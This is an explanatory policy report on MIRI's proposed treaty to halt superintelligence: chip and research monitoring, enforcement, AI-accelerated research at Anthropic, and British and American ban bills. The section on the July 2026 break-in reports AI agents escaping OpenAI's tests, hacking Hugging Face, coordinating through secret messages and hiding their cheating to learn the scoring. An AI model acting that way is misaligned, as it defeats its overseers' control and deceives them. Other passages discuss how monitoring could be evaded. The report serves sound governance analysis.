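Large data centres are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the buildings, power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough electricity to disguise a data centre's power use. For medium-sized clusters, governments would rely more on sales records and interviews with the technicians who build and maintain data centres. They could find some of the smallest clusters through sting operations, or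 by paying owners to come forward.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By their own figures, a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips could complete a prohibited run within a couple of months, so the chip plan is probably weakest against clusters of that size.

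Owners would keep their chips, though a university or small company might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A large data centre could stay where it was, under monitoring. Inspectors could check what the chips were doing by installing cameras, measuring electricity use and rerunning some of the declared work. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than inference because current training methods move much more data between chips. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

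Better security built into the chips might eventually make remote monitoring possible, but MIRI cites an estimate that this would take two to five years to develop. Until then, foreign inspectors would need regular access to private data centres and some way of checking military ones. The draft allows special arrangements for sensitive sites, such as more automated monitoring and fewer visits, but leaves the details to later negotiation.

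New chips would be easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory these chips use. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, but there would still be far fewer factories to monitor than data centres.

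### Why restrict research too?

Better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, by about threefold a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a permitted training run would match one 27 times larger after three years:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

A legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one trained today with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to MIRI, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

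The chip limit would weaken just as fast. Sixteen H100s need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision. After three years of such progress, they could train an equally capable model in under two months. After five years, a single H100 could train one in about three months. Governments could keep lowering both limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that such monitoring is possible and thinks it would be wrong to try.

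Threefold is also the low end of Barnett's estimates, which range from 3 to 60 times a year. At the highest rate, a permitted run would gain the same 27-fold advantage in about ten months. The wide range partly undermines the plan's numbers, since nobody can choose a safe limit without knowing how quickly it will go out of date. But it strengthens the case for restricting research, because a high rate would soon make a limit on compute alone useless.

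Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own. Steady progress would give governments time to lower their limits, but a jump of that size might not. They also worry about different kinds of AI that might need little compute. They argue that large improvements are still possible, since people learn from far less data than current models do.

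The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on faster AI chips, and on better ways to make the chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots for particular tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

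That boundary would be difficult to draw. A chemist who trains a drug-discovery model more efficiently might find a method that works for language models too. MIRI hopes the restrictions can be fairly narrow but admits that they may have to be broad within AI. The version on the book's website would restrict research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning. The November version is slightly narrower and would restrict such research only if it could materially advance superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

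### How would anyone check the research?

This is the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because people can do important research with very little equipment. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett of the training methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100s. The draft allows anyone to own twice that without monitoring, so those innovations could have come from a legal private cluster. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

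However, a method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so a secret group would eventually need many more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful. If it used a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice a training method that was not on the approved list. Monitoring large clusters therefore makes secret discoveries harder to test and use, and restricting research in turn keeps the chip limit from going out of date.

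A secret data centre would undermine both, and Scher considers this the most difficult problem. Researchers there could test their ideas and train a large model without using any monitored chips. Of the 28 measures he lists, Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising for finding hidden projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

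For organisations that inspectors already knew about, Scher favours automated checks. An AI could review a company's code and report only possible violations, so foreign inspectors would not learn the company's trade secrets. Inspectors could also interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk companies and require approval before publication. He also includes lie detectors, but admits that scientists have not shown they are reliable for this kind of screening.

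Some of this is practical because there are so few leading researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Millions of people know the basics, but most could not advance the frontier. A government that secretly hired dozens of leading experts would have trouble hiding their disappearance from public work.

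The threat of prison would also discourage most people and investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 27-fold improvement would take 30 years instead of three at the threefold rate, but only about eight years at the 60-fold rate. Nobody knows whether progress would slow in proportion to effort, but the example shows that imperfect research restrictions could still give the halt a chance of lasting for decades.

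Automated research would remove much of this advantage. A project that used AI systems as researchers would employ fewer people who might report it, and could copy those systems as often as its hardware allowed. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. One benefit he sees is that people would object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers. But inspectors could monitor only the systems they knew about.

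Scher also warns that governments could misuse the system to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. Overall, he is uncertain how easy the restrictions would be to verify.

### What would happen to a violator

Countries that joined could keep buying AI chips and using existing models under supervision. The coalition would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. If a country outside the coalition built up an AI project anyway, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.

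If those measures failed, or there was no time to try them, any member could take what Scher and colleagues call a Protective Action. This might be a cyberattack on the project, the seizure of its chips or a military strike on its data centre. The member would need credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence or about to try. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the action as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government.

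This provision puts the most controversial part of Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay into legal language, with more conditions. MIRI cites as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. MIRI includes the provision openly because it thinks a clear threat is more likely to deter violators.

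The council would review each attack for compliance, but the attacker would not need permission beforehand. Because the council decides unanimously, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but the country attacked might be one that never joined and so never made that promise.

A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice, then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack the project. MIRI acknowledges that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, so it suggests optional safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's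 clusters.

### When the halt would end

The agreement would have no end date, unlike ControlAI's 2024 plan for a 20-year ban on superintelligence. None of its articles sets conditions for resuming development. The council could change the main text whenever its members agreed, and the technical body could raise a training limit unless a council member objected.

Elsewhere in their report, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions under which a single, globally monitored project might proceed carefully. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and an established consensus would have to exist that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. World leaders could decide to deal with unemployment and concentration of power before the project went ahead.

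These conditions are more detailed than those in the October statement, but they do not include public support, and they are only suggestions. As long as the council had two members, the American and Chinese governments could end the halt without asking anyone else, or keep it in place even after most scientists were satisfied.

MIRI wants governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take. It accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fears that this would not be enough. It also recognises that the agreement could fail earlier. If a secret project seemed close to success, leaders might have to choose between letting it build superintelligence first and abandoning the agreement to build their own.

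### How countries might get there

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In an appendix, they imagine six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching ways to verify an agreement.
2. They set up secure communication channels, privately share information about their most important AI systems every year, and warn each other before large training runs.
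3. They negotiate limits on chips, training and research, and test the inspection methods together.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence would cause.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages would be useful even if the countries never reached the fourth, because each government would know more about what the other was building. But no limit on training would apply until the fourth stage, and none of the stages has a date. The gradual path is more realistic politically, but chips would keep spreading and training methods would keep improving in the meantime, so every year spent on it would make the final agreement harder to enforce.

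To reduce that cost, Barnett recommends preparations that governments could make without agreeing to a halt. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. AI companies would have to report their models' abilities and any incidents. Barnett argues that much of this would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI development or make it safer, so officials could support it without sharing MIRI's view of the danger.

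The proposal has changed little. In a May 2026 guide, MIRI repeated the limits on training and chips that it had chosen for the training methods of 2025. The guide describes a shorter path to adoption and says that the council might only ever include the United States and China. It also suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could make governments act quickly.

Much of the agreement's detail has yet to be drafted. The November report leaves a precise definition of AI chips, and the methods for monitoring their production, to annexes that nobody has written. In his June 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 ways inspectors could look for forbidden research but deliberately does not say which research to forbid.

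## Has AI progress since 2025 outrun the proposed agreement?

AI progress since 2025 has partly outrun the proposed agreement. Limits on chips would still stop most groups from training a model much larger than today's. But by late 2026 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic so much that, by MIRI's own reasoning, limits on training were probably no longer enough. Governments would also have to control what people do with some existing models, which is where the draft agreement is weakest.

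### When training limits stop being enough

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon. But they warned that governments would have to control inference as well as training once running a model could cause a catastrophe or "substantially automate AI development". The forecasts they cited gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research.

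They did not say how much automation counts as substantial. A strict reading would require a model that could replace a company's researchers. On a looser reading, AI would only need to make those researchers much faster, since that also produces better training methods sooner.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

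Estimates of the acceleration vary with the data and method used. METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

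On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold can be met in two ways, which roughly match the two readings of MIRI's condition. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to that. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI responsible for a substantial part of it.

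Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so the decision is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. But the earlier measurements were also close to the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not yet done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

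Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. His remark is less precise than the October finding, so it is weak evidence against it.

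No company has shown that it meets the strict reading of MIRI's condition, but Anthropic probably meets the looser one. One company is enough to matter because its models would still exist when an agreement took effect.

### What a doubling implies

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling of overall progress requires a far larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

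Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, a speed-up of two to three times therefore needs four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

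Faster AI research would make a delay in reaching the agreement more damaging. MIRI assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year. If the whole field moved two to three times as fast, the yearly cut would be 3² to 3³, or 9- to 27-fold. A one-year delay would then weaken the training limits as much as two or three years would at the pace MIRI assumed.

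Cotra's formula gives more reason for optimism about a halt once it is in force. Under it, a secret group with a thousandth of Anthropic's experiment compute would need a thousand times the labour to keep up. AI labour also needs chips, so limits on chips would slow automated research as well as training. But the formula is very simple, and it would not hold for an AI that learned much more from small experiments.

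Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis.

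### What existing models can do

The draft would stop companies from training successors to their best models but let people keep using existing models. Each pressure below weakens a different rule. The amendments are possible changes that MIRI has not proposed.

| Pressure | Rule that weakens | Possible amendment | Cost in intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models far above 10²⁴ FLOP | Permission to keep using existing models | Register them all, guard the weights and check that nobody uses them for AI research | Rival governments learn about unreleased models and see records of how staff use them |
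| Open-weight models | Exemption for private clusters of up to 16 H100s | Ban new releases of powerful models, and lower the exemption | Small for a ban on releases; a lower exemption brings in more universities and small companies |
| More computation at the time of use | Limits based on training compute | Limit how much computation a user can give to one task, and count computation used to make training data | Data centres keep records of their customers' work |

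A company's most capable models may be unreleased. Mowshowitz notes that counting Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Inspectors who relied on a list of released models would miss the ones most useful for research. The draft's research ban applies whoever does the work, and owners of monitored data centres would have to show that their chips were not being used for banned research. However, MIRI designed the system mainly to catch training, and a model doing AI research can look much like a model writing ordinary software.

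Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Most of the capable ones are now Chinese. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. If that is still true and the company publishes its weights, anyone could download a model able to automate research about six months after the first such model appeared.

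The owner of 16 H100s could run such a model, if it fitted in their memory, without any monitoring. The owner could also train it further. At the slower speed used earlier for these chips, 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would reach the draft's limit on further training in:

10²³ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about five months

After that, the owner would be breaking the agreement but would be unlikely to be caught. An exemption of four chips would extend the five months to about 19 months, but inspectors would have to find many more owners.

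A ban on publishing the weights of powerful new models would be much easier to enforce, since models are published openly. It would have to take effect before a dangerous release. Barnett lists the release of a catastrophically dangerous model among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

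### Can more computation replace training?

Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. On some benchmarks, a model without this ability would have needed ten times the training compute to score as well. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that such gains could undermine legal limits based on training compute. If a user can make a small model perform like a large one by running it longer, a limit on the model's training achieves less.

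A fellow of MIRI's technical governance programme tested this on published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Extra inference computation helped less and less, and scores eventually levelled off in every period. Models with more training scored higher when using the same amount of inference computation. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (small pieces of text) to match the scores of 10²⁵ FLOP models using 111,300.

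By those numbers, the smaller model needed about 14 times as many tokens to make up for having a tenth of the training. Ruiloba Portilla gives a different figure, roughly 25 times, but both are within the 10- to 100-fold range that earlier researchers had estimated. Either way, running for longer could give a model at the draft's limit the equivalent of roughly ten times more training compute, but probably not a thousand times more.

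The trade was worse on harder problems. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. This is reassuring because AI research is also hard. But the most computation that models could use productively generally grew over time, and the post did not measure what large teams of agents could do together. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their own models with 10,000 times more compute than ordinary customers.

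Ord also described a way to turn extra computation into a better model. A company runs a model for a long time to produce excellent answers, then trains a new model of similar size to give those answers quickly. The training run might stay below the legal limit, so a useful limit would need to count the computation that produced the answers. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies repeat this process, but the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the process cheaper.

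The need for computation also helps a halt in one way. Ord argued that open-weight models matter less if they need a large data centre to produce their best results, since most people who download them do not have one. Falling costs would weaken that protection, but they come partly from new, smaller models, and a halt would slow the arrival of those models.

### Checking what running models do

MIRI's governance team has been working on this problem. In July 2026, MIRI summarised several methods for checking work in a data centre whose owner and inspectors do not trust each other. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that uses a chip's memory use and power consumption to tell whether it is training a model, without reading the data on the chip. But the classifier would not catch a company that declared it was running inference and used an existing model to do forbidden research,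 because the chips would still be doing inference.

Naci Cankaya and colleagues proposed attaching a device to every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The device would send a coded fingerprint of the data to another site. Inspectors could not read the data from the fingerprint, but they could later ask the owner for some of the data and check whether it matched. In another paper, Cankaya showed that inspectors could rerun a model's work and get exactly the same output, even on different hardware, which would make it harder to hide cheating in small discrepancies.

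Inspectors could use these methods to establish what a model had done, but someone would still have to decide whether that was forbidden research. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that governments could fit quickly to existing data centres. According to the paper, checking only total training compute or the split between training and inference would not be enough. If so, inspectors or their software would have to examine the content of some work, including that of customers not involved in AI research.

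AI companies may build part of this system for their own reasons. Zinner reports that Anthropic plans to record its critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Foreign inspectors could ask for access to similar records instead of installing a second system, though a company would probably strongly resist giving its rivals' governments that access.

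Regulators who did not want a halt would also have to tell AI research apart from ordinary use. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests measuring automated AI research and, beyond some threshold, encouraging companies to move computing power into serving customers or making AI safer. IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Its plan would cost much less than a halt, but would still depend on separating research from ordinary use.

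### Are chips still the best place to enforce a halt?

The strongest argument that the agreement could still work is that all large-scale AI needs chips, which very few companies can make. Running thousands of AI systems that do research takes a lot of hardware, just as training does, so inspectors who tracked chips from the factory could limit both, even if they could not perfectly tell one use from the other.

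Rahman's work on distributed training, which MIRI also summarised in July, shows that a developer could train a frontier model by linking many groups of chips over the internet, each too small to require monitoring. Rahman estimated that a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than $4 billion of hardware. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the largest private cluster the draft allows, that would buy up to 8,000 clusters. Inspectors who tracked chip sales would have a good chance of noticing such a purchase. A run just above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need much less hardware and be easier to hide. As defences, Rahman recommends chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers and limits on unregistered hardware.

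Controlling the chip supply is much less effective against a dangerous model that runs on a few chips people already own. Nobody has shown that any current open-weight model is dangerous enough to defeat a halt in this way, but each more capable release makes it more likely that one will be.

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher plan in which governments would shut down existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so people could keep using safe models, and relied on inspectors to catch anyone who misused the chips. That choice was reasonable when the main danger was a new training run, but it is harder to defend if the models already running can do AI research themselves.

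## Have lawmakers taken up the demand?

In September 2026, a British MP and two members of the US Congress proposed laws to ban superintelligence. Neither country has passed such a ban, and the British government has refused to support one. British lawmakers have been more willing to endorse binding safety rules than a ban, and ControlAI's largest count of supporters covers only support for those rules.

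### One briefing at a time

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers systematically in November 2024, a month after it published its plan for a 20-year ban. Its staff meet MPs and peers, explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and invite them to support a public statement. By mid-2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed the statement. Some of them may have signed without a briefing, so these numbers don't give a success rate.

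The supporters agreed to fairly mild wording. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and Britain should deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A licensing law would satisfy that demand, and compulsory testing might too. The promise came from the Labour Party's election manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to do what their party had told voters it would do. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that the government had not introduced a bill after more than a year.

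Some supporters also have aims that partly conflict with a halt. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the campaign for ControlAI. She told Fortune (2026) that Britain was "being left behind when it comes to AI development" and needed to keep "even a tiny stake" in it. That is mainly a reason for Britain to build more AI, though someone can believe it and still oppose superintelligence.

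In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a debate by calling the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported it. The proposal resembles the "off-switch" that MIRI wanted in 2024, but covers only one country's data centres. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

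### What the July break-in changed

After AI agents escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the incident a main argument for the proposed superintelligence ban they announced on 3 September. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, more than 1,000 agents had sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

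Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to each other that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. METR's investigation found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. That aim is much more limited than overthrowing a government, but the agents had coordinated against their instructions unprompted.

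Sanders and Casar also said their bill would hold the companies to their own promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its technology got beyond its ability to operate safely, Meta had said it would stop too, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The bill would go further than these promises, because each company had kept the right to judge when its own models were too dangerous, while the bill would pause advanced development whatever the companies thought.

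In Britain, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that without action the attack would be "the first of many incidents". On 7 September, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions in several cases that summer. Narayan (2026) disclosed in *Artificial intelligence update* that the government's own AI Security Institute was among the organisations reporting such an incident. The next day, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

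The incident probably affected the timing of the bills more than their content. ControlAI had drafted the British bill by May, and Sanders had quoted FLI's call for a prohibition in another bill in March. MIRI had hoped early policy work might prove useful in this way.

The incident, however, is a better argument for the parts of the two bills that deal with weaker systems than for a ban on superintelligence. Hardly anyone would call the models behind the agents superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence alone would have allowed OpenAI to build and test them.

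### The British bill

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. He introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article, reports on both the bill and the American proposal.

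ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence, so a system that had solved every open problem in mathematics would be legal if it could do none of those things. This partly answers Dean Ball's objection that any legal definition would cover useful systems.

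But the draft's restrictions on what it calls precursors would reach much further. Ministers would have to list at least four precursor skills, covering an AI's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology on its own. Anyone who set out to make a system materially better at one of these would commit a crime. If a system improved by accident, a court would presume that its developer had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to show that the developer had acted unreasonably.

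Frontier models keep improving at some of these skills. Narayan told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks the models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A British developer could therefore find it hard to train a more capable general model without risking prosecution, and the ban would nearly halt frontier development in Britain.

The draft would also ban automated AI research, meaning work intended to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each stage. A British court, like MIRI's inspectors, would struggle to tell banned research from ordinary programming, although it could consider a company's aims as well as what its chips were doing.

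Individuals could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The ban would have no end date and no conditions for lifting it. It would cover projects that did a substantial part of their work in Britain, but not those run wholly abroad. That would probably include much of what Google DeepMind does in London.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter supporting the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The letter is a much better measure of support for a ban than ControlAI's list of over 100 names. The signatories came from several parties but made up only about 5% of the members of both houses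 of Parliament.

The government said the bill was not the right approach but did not rule out narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill has little chance without the government's support, because bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

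Its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. MPs evidently did not debate it then, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP on ControlAI's list of supporters, planned to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems.

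Burnham took up part of the demand on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: controllable AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection of the public from misuse. He promised the international action through the G20 that the letter's signatories had asked for, but he did not promise a ban. Companies could meet all four guardrails while continuing to build more powerful models, provided they could keep those models under control.

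### Sanders's two bills

Sanders first tried to slow AI by stopping data centre construction. On 25 March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A draft of the bill from Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter and FLI's October 2025 statement among its reasons.

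The moratorium is a blunt way to pursue a halt. It needs no definition of superintelligence, and inspectors could easily check compliance. But companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres, and better training methods would let them get more from the same chips. The moratorium would also block new data centres meant for medical research or ordinary business software.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September, is aimed directly at AI development.

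| | US data centre moratorium | US superintelligence ban | British superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence for good, and advanced AI for a time | Superintelligence, automated AI research and work to improve dangerous skills |
| What counts as superintelligence | No definition needed | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that could defeat or bypass the state's security forces or government |
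| What ends it | A later law that expressly lifts it | For the pause, a working regulator with safety rules; for the ban, only repeal | Only repeal |
| International part | Limits on chip exports to countries without AI safety laws | A policy of seeking agreements and using export controls | A legal duty to seek a worldwide ban |

The pause in the September bill would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules for developing and reviewing advanced systems. A board of experts would advise the department. Sanders and Casar want it to monitor frontier systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

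People who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means it would have to dissolve.

The pause would probably matter most in the first few years. Congress could quickly create a department and then fail to fund it, or senators could refuse to confirm its head, leaving advanced development frozen in the meantime. A government that wanted AI to continue could instead write weak rules and end the pause within months. Neither outcome would depend on progress in alignment research, which is the condition that matters to MIRI.

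### Would the American ban cover today's models?

The American definition of superintelligence could plausibly cover models that people already use. Under the sponsors' summary, a system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The best models of late 2026 can match skilled people at programming, mathematics and much office work, which many people would call a broad range. The definition does not require a system to match humans at everything, so a model could qualify even if it still fails at things most people find easy.

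The summary also leaves open which humans a model should be compared with. A model may write better legal arguments than the average adult but worse ones than an experienced lawyer, and a court could choose either comparison.

The sponsors probably do not intend to ban today's models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. A judge might also read the definition narrowly, because if every frontier model were already a superintelligence, the new department under the bill would have no advanced systems left to approve. Press reports described the ban as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability, a higher threshold than matching it. Even that wording would be risky for developers, since models already exceed most people in many subjects.

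The bill's treatment of precursors raises the same problem. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Current models can already deceive people. The department might let a developer remove that ability instead of destroying the model, but it is doubtful that anyone could, because a system that understands people well enough to write a convincing novel can probably also deceive them.

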